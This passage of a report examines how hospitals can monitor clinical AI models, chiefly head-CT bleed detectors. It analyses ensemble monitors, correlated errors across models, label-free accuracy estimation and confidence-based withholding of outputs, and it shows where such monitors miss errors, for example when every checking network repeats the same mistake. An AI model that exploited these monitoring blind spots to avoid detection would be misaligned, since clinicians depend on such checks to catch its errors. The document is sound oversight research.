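When an AI predicts a quantity, protecting every sizable group of patients without naming the groups beforehand usually requires very wide ranges. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that guaranteeing 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients is essentially no easier than guaranteeing 99.5% coverage overall. The guarantee becomes practical if the hospital limits it to a simple collection of groups and has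 enough cases. A hospital could therefore get a guarantee for women over 70 scanned on a particular machine, but it would apply to the group as a whole, not to each patient in it.

These proofs rule out only guarantees that need no assumptions. If similar patients have similar outcomes, a method can approach conditional coverage as the number of cases grows. But a hospital cannot confirm this assumption for an unusual patient, the kind most likely to need the check.

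### When six models agree

Agreement among several models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make mistakes on different patients.

Suppose a primary model and five others each answer "bleed" or "no bleed", and each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all six are wrong with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and all six are right with probability 0.9⁶, or 53.1%. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is

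0.000001 / (0.531441 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000019

or about two in a million.

Now suppose that 3% of cases fool all six models, perhaps because the bleed is very faint. Each model still has a 10% error rate overall, so it is wrong on 7.2% of the remaining cases, and those errors are independent. All six are right on 0.97 × 0.928⁶, or about 61.9% of cases. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is now

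0.03 / (0.03 + 0.619) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6%, which is more than 20,000 times the earlier figure. The radiologist would see the same six matching answers in both situations.

Unanimous agreement still reduces the chance of error here from 10% to 4.6%. But a monitor that flags every case without unanimous agreement flags 35% of cases. The primary model is right on about four in five of these, and the monitor still misses 30% of the primary model's errors. Measuring how often a real group of models is unanimously wrong requires cases with ground truth, and tests on stored scans have done this.

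For two models, the effect of shared errors has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

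The same arithmetic applies to errors on scans. If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both are wrong on 3.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The errors of any two of the six models in the example with shared errors also have a correlation of 0.28. This value is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 in one of their main comparisons.

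In a study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different developers reduced shared mistakes only slightly, if at all. With one method of reading the models' internal values, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of the shared mistakes, so a hospital may not benefit from choosing a second model that differs more from the first but is less accurate.

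Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a larger group of models will all fail together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and each pair is wrong together on three. If those are the same three cases for every pair, all three models fail together 3% of the time. If each pair fails on a different three cases, all three never fail together, even though the pairwise correlations are the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general. The paper also reports a test in which all 67 language models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Models that all fail on an open-ended mathematics problem may still give different answers, but on a bleed-or-no-bleed task they must all give the same wrong answer.

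Other tests of language models have also found shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been less than one such item in the whole test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong. It also reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, as does *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). If this holds for clinical AI, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

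The most direct medical evidence that different models tend to fail on the same cases comes from *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that outline structures such as polyps and brain tumors on images. An outline counted as a failure if its quality fell in roughly the bottom third of all scores for the task. Groups of four models built on different pretrained networks were worth only 1.56 to 2.92 independent models on average, depending on the task. These were simple research models, so the figures may not apply to commercial products, but they are a good reason not to count every additional model as an independent opinion.

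Choi and colleagues calculate this effective number as M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their failures. The six models that are all wrong on the same 3% of cases would be worth about 2.5 independent ones. Even this figure can make unanimous agreement look safer than it is, because 2.5 independent models with a 10% error rate would all be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

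A radiologist's opinion is not fully independent of a model's, even if the radiologist never saw the model's result. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that in screening mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, so a radiologist's report and an AI result can share a mistake.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, of which exactly one is true. A hospital could ask a model whether a scan shows a bleed and, separately, whether it is free of bleeding. If two models answer yes to both questions, both are wrong on the same question. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. Most of the shared errors produced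 no contradiction, because the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

### Accuracy without labels

No monitor can guarantee a single output. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases is also impossible without assumptions about how the data have changed. Even complete knowledge of the original labelled data and the new inputs is not enough, because the relationship between inputs and correct answers may have changed.

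Suppose a detector returns "bleed" whenever a scan contains a bright spot. In 1,000 validation scans, 100 had a bright spot, and 80 of these showed a bleed. Another 10 scans had a bleed but no bright spot, so the detector was right on 97% of scans. A year later, 200 of 1,000 scans have a bright spot, and there are at least three possible explanations for the increase.

| What changed | Wrong "bleed" outputs | Missed bleeds | Accuracy | Share of "bleed" outputs that are right |
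|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spots became more common but mean the same as before | 40 | 9 | 95% | 80% |
| Bleeds became more common but look the same as before | 17 | 23 | 96% | 91% |
| A new scanner produces bright artifacts | 120 | 10 | 87% | 40% |

Statisticians call the change in the first row covariate shift and the one in the second row label shift. Each has a known method for estimating accuracy, but Garg and colleagues show that a method that is correct for one is wrong for the other. Neither method works for the new scanner. If the detector's only input is whether there is a bright spot, the unlabelled data are identical in all three situations.

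The result is about average accuracy, but it also limits monitors that judge individual outputs. If a monitor could always tell which outputs were wrong, a hospital could calculate the model's accuracy by counting the flags. No method can calculate accuracy without labels after every possible change, so no label-free monitor can reliably identify wrong outputs after every such change. Adding models or using a more sophisticated confidence score does not remove the need for an assumption.

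Methods that rely on assumptions can still work well. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on validation data so that the share of cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. On a range of standard datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if a detector were as confident about the new scanner's artifacts as about real bleeds, the estimate would barely change while accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

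Two newer methods have the same limitation. The algorithm in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is designed to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model less accurate, and is proven to do so under certain assumptions about the change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents a tool that estimates accuracy from confidence scores. It recommends manual review or more labelling when the estimate falls below an acceptable level, confidence scores disagree strongly, or the estimated prevalence moves far from its value in validation. These triggers are sensible, but a confident model that is wrong in a new way might set off none of them.

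A small number of labels can show which explanation is right when the unlabelled data can't. A radiologist who read 50 of the 200 scans marked "bleed" would find about 40 marked correctly if bright spots had become more common, 46 if bleeds had, and 20 if the scanner was producing artifacts. Fifty readings would almost certainly be enough to identify the scanner problem, but telling the other two explanations apart would probably take more.

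## Tests on stored scans of second models that check a first

In tests on stored scans with known answers, disagreement between models helps to find wrong outputs. But in the most detailed test, all five checking networks repeated a commercial detector's mistake on 22% of the bleeds it had missed, and their flags caught only about 19%.

### Five networks and a commercial detector

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a monitor made of five neural networks. Each network performs the same task as the primary model, detecting bleeds on head CTs. The Stanford team released the work as a preprint and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025.

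The five networks have different designs and process scans in three dimensions. They were trained on 18,370 head CTs that the Radiological Society of North America released for a 2019 competition, about 41% of which showed a bleed. For a new scan, each network processes overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its probabilities and returns "bleed" or "no bleed". The monitor counts how many of the five outputs match the primary model's, so agreement ranges from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The monitor needs only the scan and the primary model's output.

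The radiologist sees the result as a color. Green means more confidence than usual in the primary model's output, yellow means about the same, and red means less. Only red counts as a flag.

| Networks that agree with the primary model | Primary model says "bleed" | Primary model says "no bleed" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Green | Green |
| 3 or 4 | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 or 2 | Red | Yellow |
| 0 | Red | Red |

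The monitor therefore flags a "no bleed" output only if all five networks contradict it. Fang and colleagues chose these thresholds with radiologists' advice, so that accuracy in the green and red groups would differ significantly from the primary model's overall accuracy. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same scans they used for the test, which tends to make a monitor look better than it would on new patients.

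The test used 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The team monitored two detectors, an FDA-cleared commercial product and an open-source model that had come second in the 2019 competition. They retrained the open-source model on half of the competition scans and its monitor on the other half, so the two did not learn from the same patients. They could not ensure this for the commercial product, because they did not know whether its vendor had also used the competition scans. Results for the two detectors were similar, and the preprint gives full counts for the commercial one.

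### What unanimous agreement was worth

| Primary model's output | All five agree, output right | All five agree, output wrong | At least one disagrees, output right | At least one disagrees, output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 | 843 |
| "No bleed" | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 | 2,076 |
| Total | 1,479 | 138 | 848 | 454 | 2,919 |

The preprint labels the rows only as positive and negative for hemorrhage, which could describe either the scan or the detector's output. The totals fit only if the labels describe the output. In that case, the 783 correct "bleed" outputs and the 532 wrong "no bleed" outputs add up to the 1,315 scans with a bleed.

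The detector missed 532 bleeds, and all five networks also output "no bleed" for 117 (22%) of them. A radiologist would have seen a green signal on each of those 117 scans. All five networks matched the detector on 964 "no bleed" outputs, of which those 117 (12%) were wrong.

Bleeds are rarer in most hospitals than in this test set, so most hospitals would see fewer wrong endorsements. If the networks' behavior on scans with and without a bleed stays the same, the share of unanimously supported "no bleed" outputs that are wrong at 5% prevalence is

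(0.05 × 117/1,315) / (0.05 × 117/1,315 + 0.95 × 847/1,604) ≈ 0.009

The same calculation gives the other figures in the last column.

| Prevalence | Share of all "no bleed" outputs that are wrong | Share that are wrong when all five networks agree |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (test set) | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% | 15.3% | 6.7% |
| 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Unanimous agreement thus reduces the risk of a missed bleed by a little more than half. That is useful, but a radiologist still could not skip reading the scan, because even at 5% prevalence, about one in 114 scans marked green for "no bleed" would contain a bleed.

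Stanford Medicine presents the joint failures more favorably, saying that the monitor failed to detect a wrong output in only 4% of cases. The 4% is 138 of all 2,919 scans, most of which contained no error to detect. All the networks agreed with the detector on 23% of its 592 errors.

Fang and colleagues also examined what makes the networks agree. They used 281 scans for which annotators had recorded details such as the volume of blood, the patient's position and the scanner settings. On scans with a bleed, volume was by far the strongest predictor of full agreement. On scans without one, features that resemble blood made agreement less likely. Full agreement is therefore most likely on scans that a radiologist would also find easy.

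The commercial detector was also unusually easy to improve on. It found only 60% of the bleeds, while *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%. All five networks classified 117 of the scans with a bleed as having none, so they would have agreed with any other detector that missed the same bleeds. A detector with 90% sensitivity would have missed about 132 of the 1,315 bleeds. If most of the 117 were among them, the monitor would have agreed with most of that detector's misses.

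### Gains and false alarms on the same scale

To judge whether the flags were worthwhile, Fang and colleagues compared the improvement in accuracy with the rate of false alarms. They repeated the calculation at three levels of prevalence by varying the proportion of scans with a bleed that they drew from the test set. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* gives the largest gain in the published version as 38.57%, while the preprint gives it as 38%.

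| Prevalence | "Bleed" outputs: relative gain in accuracy | "Bleed" outputs: false alarms | "No bleed" outputs: relative gain in accuracy | "No bleed" outputs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38.6% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that flagging "bleed" outputs is worthwhile at every prevalence, but that flagging "no bleed" outputs is worthwhile only at 30%. However, they report the gain as a percentage of the detector's accuracy on that type of output, and false alarms as a percentage of all scans. At 5% prevalence, about 46% of the detector's "bleed" outputs are right. A relative gain of 38.6% raises this to about 63%, but it applies only to the roughly 65 of every 1,000 scans that get a "bleed" output.

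The percentages and counts imply that the monitor flagged about 19 of the 60 wrong "bleed" outputs and about 100 of the 532 missed bleeds, or about one in five of the detector's errors. It endorsed slightly more of the missed bleeds than it flagged. It also raised about 63 false alarms. The approximate figures per 1,000 scans are as follows:

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
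|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "bleed" outputs flagged | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Correct "bleed" outputs flagged | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Missed bleeds flagged | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Correct "no bleed" outputs flagged | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Missed bleeds endorsed by all five networks | 27 | 13 | 4 |

On this scale, the flags on "no bleed" outputs look better than Fang and colleagues suggest. At 5% prevalence, the monitor raises about 14 false alarms and catches 4 missed bleeds. Many hospitals would accept that trade-off, because a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm means a radiologist takes a second look at a scan already on the screen.

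The flags on "bleed" outputs look less valuable. A radiologist can often dismiss a false "bleed" at a glance, so a warning about one helps little. A flag on a real bleed can do harm if it leads the radiologist to ignore a correct output. At 30% prevalence, about half of the flags on "bleed" outputs would be on real bleeds.

The hospital could also make the monitor more sensitive by having it flag every "no bleed" output that at least one network contradicted. The monitor would then catch 415 of the 532 missed bleeds instead of about 100. At 5% prevalence, it would flag 16 of the 20 missed bleeds in every 1,000 scans, but also 413 correct "no bleed" outputs. Radiologists would probably ignore a flag that appeared on more than two in five scans.

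### What the comparison assumes

The gains in accuracy depend on radiologists correcting every flagged error, which Fang and colleagues assumed but did not test. Radiologists miss bleeds too. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, studied 3,902 head CTs from an emergency hospital in Stockholm. The radiologists who first read the scans, usually trainees, missed 24 of 176 bleeds, and the specialists who reread the scans within a few days missed eight.

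A second problem is that the comparison starts from the detector working alone, whereas in practice a radiologist reads every scan and would find many of the missed bleeds without a monitor. The first readers in Stockholm found 86% of all bleeds. If radiologists found the same share of the bleeds that the detector missed, they would find 86 of the 100 flagged bleeds without a flag, and the monitor could add at most 14. It could add more if radiologists found a smaller share, since bleeds that fool a detector are often hard for people too, but some radiologists would then also overlook them after a warning.

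Järlevi and colleagues similarly assume, when they calculate the result of combining a radiologist with a detector, that the radiologist accepts every correct "bleed" output and rejects every wrong one. They call the result an idealized upper bound and plan a prospective study to see how far actual use falls short of it.

It is also unclear which patients the three levels of prevalence represent. Stanford Medicine says the net gain for "no bleed" outputs occurs at the prevalence typical of emergency departments, and Carey also links the 30% figure to emergency care. But the preprint's survey of 8,935 Stanford scans found bleeds in 34.8% of inpatients, 9.1% of outpatients and 6.5% of emergency patients. In Stockholm, where the study counted only each patient's initial scan, prevalence was 4.5%. The 5% figures are therefore the best fit for an emergency department unless its own records show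 otherwise.

Recalculating the figures for a different mix of scans also does not account for differences in how the bleeds look. Many inpatients with a bleed may be having a repeat scan of a large bleed that doctors already know about, while an emergency patient may have a small, fresh one. If so, the recalculated figures would overstate how often the networks agree in emergency patients with a bleed, or understate how often both networks miss the bleed.

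No clinician saw the monitor's signals during the test. Stanford Medicine states that the monitor increased clinicians' confidence in more than half of cases, but this appears to be the share of scans on which all five networks agreed with the detector (1,617 of 2,919). Fang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the monitor helps improve the overall performance of AI tools. In the published abstract, they wrote instead that it can help physicians recognize when confidence is low. The later claim fits the evidence better, but only an experiment with clinicians can confirm it.

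### Using another commercial detector as the monitor

A hospital that does not want to train its own networks could buy a second detector and compare the two products' outputs. The Stockholm study shows how much the result would depend on which product does the checking. Järlevi and colleagues ran three commercial detectors on the same scans. Aidoc made one, and the vendors of the other two asked to remain anonymous.

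| | Bleeds found (of 176) | Bleeds missed | Wrong "bleed" outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 108 | 68 | 105 |
| Product B | 112 | 64 | 94 |
| Aidoc | 159 | 17 | 39 |

The study was not designed to test one product as a monitor for another, but its totals limit the possible results. Since Aidoc's detector missed only 17 bleeds, it must have found at least 51 of the 68 that product A missed. A hospital using product A would have gained a lot from having Aidoc's detector check it, but would have gained more by replacing product A with Aidoc's detector.

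In the opposite arrangement, product A could have caught at most 17 bleeds that Aidoc's detector missed. Product A also produced 105 wrong "bleed" outputs, and Aidoc's detector shared at most 39 of them, so product A would have wrongly contradicted at least 66 of Aidoc's correct "no bleed" outputs. At least about four in five of the flags on "no bleed" outputs would have been false alarms. A second detector much weaker than the first is therefore a poor monitor, even if the two make different mistakes.

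Products A and B made somewhat different mistakes. Most of product A's false findings were in the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or in the large veins nearby. Product B's were more often in the brain tissue, and in 17 places the reviewers could find nothing that might have caused the error. Requiring two products like these to agree should screen out many false "bleed" outputs.

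Järlevi and colleagues could not tell how many bleeds were missed by both radiologists and all three detectors. They counted the 3,517 scans on which none of the five found anything as negative, without reading them again. They consider it unlikely that many important bleeds were among them, which is plausible given that two radiologists were involved. The Stanford team, by contrast, had labels for the scans on which every model agreed.

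### An earlier method that compared distributions

Researchers at CARPL.ai, a company in New Delhi, had already tried using commercial products to monitor one another. In *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called predictive divergence, which compares the primary model's outputs over a month with those of two "support" models. They tested it on 3,993 chest X-rays from one imaging clinic, using three commercial products that detect consolidation, a sign of pneumonia and some other lung diseases.

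The method describes each model's outputs as a probability distribution and measures the distance between two distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)) over all possible outputs x. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the primary model marks 10% of X-rays as positive and a support model marks 30%. The average is 20%, and with logarithms to base 2 the result is about 0.05.

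Predictive divergence compares only the distributions of two models' outputs, so it ignores which patients received which output. If two models each mark 10% of X-rays as positive but never mark the same patient, they disagree on one patient in five, yet their divergence is zero. Predictive divergence can therefore help detect drift but cannot check individual predictions.

Venugopal and colleagues treated lower divergence as a sign that the primary model was more accurate, but they had no ground truth to test this, and their results give reason to doubt it.

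| Period | Primary and first support model | Primary and second support model | The two support models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2019 | 0.116 | 0.547 | 0.590 |
| February–May 2020 (range) | 0.094–0.143 | 0.514–0.538 | 0.568–0.609 |
| June 2020 | 0.272 | 0.173 | 0.228 |

In June 2020, when COVID-19 reached the clinic's patients, the primary model's outputs diverged from the first support model's by more than the team's limit of 0.2. At the same time, they became much closer to the second support model's. Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the second support model had always marked too many X-rays as positive, so its outputs looked more like the others' once consolidation became common, even though the model had not improved. A hospital that compared the primary model only with the second support model would have concluded that its AI had become more reliable during the pandemic.

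The Ensembled Monitoring Model avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for each patient separately. It also avoids a cost that Venugopal and colleagues raise. Vendors often charge for each image analyzed, so running two support models on every X-ray could mean paying three fees instead of one.

### The cost of training a monitor for each task

A hospital that trains its own monitor avoids those fees but needs a new set of labelled scans for each task. Fang and colleagues therefore tested how much training data the monitor needed.

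They used two measures of performance, each covering every possible threshold for a flag. One combines the share of errors the monitor flags with the share of its flags that are right. The other combines the share of correct outputs it leaves unflagged with the share of unflagged outputs that are correct. Both generally improved with more training scans. In the preprint, the improvement slowed after about 10,000 scans. In the published version, according to Carey, the monitor was already close to its best performance with 4,592 scans, a quarter of the full set.

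Adding networks also helped. The measure based on flagged errors rose from one network to four and then leveled off, while the measure based on correct outputs kept rising up to five. Fang and colleagues recommend starting with four or five.

The best network size depended on the amount of training data and on prevalence. Large networks trained on all the scans generally did best, and those trained on only 918 did worst. But at 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to a training set in which 41% of scans showed a bleed. A hospital where bleeds are rare might therefore get a better monitor from less data, although this finding comes from one test set.

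If a radiologist took five minutes to label each scan, 4,592 scans would take about 383 hours and 918 would take about 77. Ten products would need ten monitors, and labeling 4,592 scans for each would take nearly two years of one person's working time. Public datasets can save this work, but few tasks have one as large as the 2019 competition's, and that dataset's license allows only academic and non-commercial use. Hospitals would also need to recheck the thresholds whenever a vendor updated its product, because the thresholds depend on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement.

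Fang and colleagues respond to concerns about labelling by suggesting that language models could extract labels from existing radiology reports. They also expect that large general-purpose networks, trained mostly on unlabelled scans, would need only a small labelled set for each task. Both approaches would reduce manual labelling, but a monitor trained on labels from reports would also learn any consistent mistakes in those reports.

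Fang and colleagues acknowledge that when the models fully agree on a wrong output, clinicians could gain false confidence and the risk of misdiagnosis could increase. They propose training future versions on artificially generated scans with faint bleeds and features that mimic blood, but have not reported testing this. The training could help with the kinds of difficult scan that researchers already know about, provided the artificial scans are realistic.

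Fang and colleagues report in a May 2026 policy brief that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. They attribute this to groups that were too rare in the training data or that differed between the training and test sets. The brief does not give the size of these gaps, so a hospital would have to measure them on its own patients before relying on a green signal for everyone.

### Monitors for other tasks

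No one seems to have published a prospective trial or a replication of the Stanford test at another hospital yet. The brief's suggestion that the findings probably extend to other clinical uses therefore relies mainly on work by other groups. Much of that work concerns segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a lesion instead of answering yes or no.

Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, tested a second model that checks outlines of polyps in colonoscopy images. Both models outline the polyp, and a program measures how far the outlines A and B overlap:

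agreement = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The vertical bars mean the number of pixels in an area, and A ∩ B is the area the two outlines share. If one model marks 100 pixels, the other marks 140, and 90 are in both, the agreement is 180/240, or 0.75. Gupta and Singla counted the primary model's outline as a failure if its overlap with the human annotation, calculated in the same way, was below 0.5.

The study tested several second models on the same 1,223 images, which allowed it to examine what makes a good one. Its main measure was the probability that a failed outline gets a lower agreement score than a successful one. This probability was 0.923 for a copy of the primary model trained separately from a different random start, and 0.960 for SegFormer, a model with a different design.

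MedSAM, a large general-purpose medical model whose design differed most from the primary model's, had the lowest score, 0.863. MedSAM needs a box marking the area to examine, and Gupta and Singla drew this box around the primary model's own outline. A second model that starts from the first model's answer is unlikely to detect that the first examined the wrong area.

These scores are higher than a clinic should expect. In 177 of the 236 failures, the primary model outlined nothing although a polyp was present. The scoring rule sets agreement to zero whenever either model outlines nothing, even if both do, so it flagged all 177 automatically. The separately trained copy had also outlined nothing on 130 of these images, but the rule still counted them as errors that the monitor had caught. Many images from a real colonoscopy show no polyp, and the same rule would flag every image on which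 both models correctly outlined nothing.

Gupta and Singla also report that, on the images where both models drew an outline, SegFormer's score fell to 0.876 and the copy's to 0.783. At the threshold they chose for SegFormer, the monitor caught 211 failures and raised 66 false alarms. Without the 177 automatic flags, it caught 34 of the remaining 59 failures, and about two in three of its flags were false alarms. At its best threshold, MedSAM caught none of the 59.

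The benefit of a different design does not appear in every study. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) compared two ways of finding poor outlines of anatomical structures on scans from outside the training data. Disagreement between two types of network scored 0.84 to 0.92 on the same kind of measure, while disagreement among copies of one network, each trained on a different part of the data, scored 0.92 to 0.94. But making these copies requires the training data, so a hospital with a black-box product would have to use a different network. The study did not validate the thresholds that a clinic would use to decide which outlines to review.

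Detecting failures may not always require several networks. In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026), a method using one network detected failures in brain tumor segmentation as well as a group of three did. The method relies on stored statistics from the network's training data, which a vendor could use but a hospital normally could not.

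A monitor can also look for signs of error without repeating the primary model's task. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* describes AQuA, a system that checks virtual staining, in which AI predicts how a tissue sample would look after a chemical stain. The primary model can produce a convincing but false pattern, and AQuA's second model searches the image for known signs of this. It reportedly detects them with 99.8% accuracy in one to two seconds per field of view. Such a monitor does not need the diagnosis, but it would have difficulty detecting a false pattern unlike those it was built to recognize.

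## Tests on stored data of models that report their own doubt

In tests on stored images, the probability a classifier gives its answer helps to find its errors, and none of the more elaborate measures of doubt has consistently done better. Models that outline organs may be an exception. On routine liver scans, disagreement within a group of networks found far more failures than the networks' probabilities did. The main weakness of using probabilities is the cut-off for withholding an output, which often stops working when the model moves to another hospital.

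### How a model can express doubt

Most image classifiers end with softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax confidence is the probability of the answer the model returns. If a model answers "bleed" with a probability of 0.92, its softmax confidence is 0.92.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network several times. If the answers vary widely, the output should be trusted less. The probability a product displays is not enough to apply this method, and normally only the vendor can do so, because it changes how the product runs. Ten passes take about ten times as much computation as one.

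A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one network, each trained from a different random start. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, describes disagreement among the copies as the signal of uncertainty. Unlike the Ensembled Monitoring Model, this method depends on the vendor, who must train the copies and run all of them on every scan.

Other scores measure how far a case lies from the training data. A network represents each image internally as a long list of numbers, and similar images should have similar lists. TrustScore divides the distance to the nearest training case with a different label by the distance to the nearest one with the predicted label. If the network labels a scan "bleed", and that scan is 2 units from the closest training scan with a bleed and 6 from the closest without one, its score is 3. Calculating the score requires the network's internal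 values and its labelled training cases, which hospitals rarely have.

Test-time augmentation runs the model on slightly altered copies of an image, such as mirrored or rotated ones, and compares or averages the results. A hospital could try this on a black-box model if the product accepts altered images and the contract has no fee per image.

### Ranking cases and dropping the least confident

A monitor based on confidence withholds the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, so a good score should be low for wrong outputs. Researchers usually show this with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases the monitor keeps (risk) against the share of cases it keeps (coverage). Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

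Suppose a model classifies ten head CTs, and a program ranks the classifications from most to least confident. The third, eighth and tenth classifications in the ranking are wrong.

| Scans kept | Coverage | Wrong outputs kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

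Withholding three scans halves the error rate among those that remain. The monitor then withholds only correct outputs until it reaches the confident mistake ranked third, so the error rate rises. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports a generalized risk, which is the number of wrong outputs kept divided by the total number of cases, including those withheld. In the example, it falls from 30% to 10% at 70% coverage and stays there until the third-ranked scan is withheld.

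The area under the curve (AUC) for error detection summarizes the ranking in a single number, the probability that a correct output has higher confidence than a wrong one. Schulam and Saria used this measure for RUE. In the example, the correct output ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong output, so the AUC is 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports results for two networks that classify brain tumors on MRI. They were right on about 96.3% of all scans, and on about 98.0% of the remaining scans after the monitor withheld the least certain 5%. In 1,000 scans, the monitor would withhold 50, which would contain about 18 of the model's 37 errors. That is a large share of the errors for little extra review, but the study used no images from outside its own dataset.

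### Nine scores on six datasets

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared softmax confidence with eight alternatives, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, TrustScore, and a small extra network trained to predict whether the main one is right. The six datasets included tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They judged the scores mainly by AUC rather than by the risk–coverage curve, because a more accurate model has a lower curve even if its confidence is no better at revealing errors.

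None of the eight methods beat softmax consistently. The scores detected errors better than chance, with an AUC above 0.75 on every dataset, but at a 20% false-alarm rate they missed a large share of the errors on most datasets. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks but not consistently better at detecting their remaining errors. TrustScore did badly on two datasets, apparently because the network's internal values did not separate the diagnoses well. Repeating the comparison with two other network designs gave the same overall result, although it left out the three methods that needed separate training.

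Some of those images were only 28 pixels wide, and the networks are now old, so the result might no longer hold. More recent work mostly supports it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, tested whether an output is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is changed slightly. Across 201 evaluations, mostly on everyday photographs, this check was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of models. For one family, its AUC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

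Kalita and Singh also explain why. If γ is the gap between the network's two highest raw scores, and Δ is the list of changes in the scores when the image changes, the answer can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of the change. With a gap of 4, the scores must move by at least 2.8. Confident outputs therefore rarely flip, whether they are right or wrong, and the softmax probabilities already reflect the gap. The check did help when noise or a deliberate attack had made the network confident in a wrong answer, though the gain under noise did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of change.

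Averaging predictions over altered images may be more useful than counting flips. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on retinal diseases, averaging reduced the error rate for glaucoma at 90% coverage from 14.5% with softmax to 10.8%. Out of 1,000 images, the monitor would keep 900, and about 97 of those outputs would be wrong instead of 131. To reach a 5% error rate, it would still have to withhold about 39% of the images. The gain varied with the model and the method, so a hospital would need to test the combination it intended to use.

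### When the model moves to another hospital

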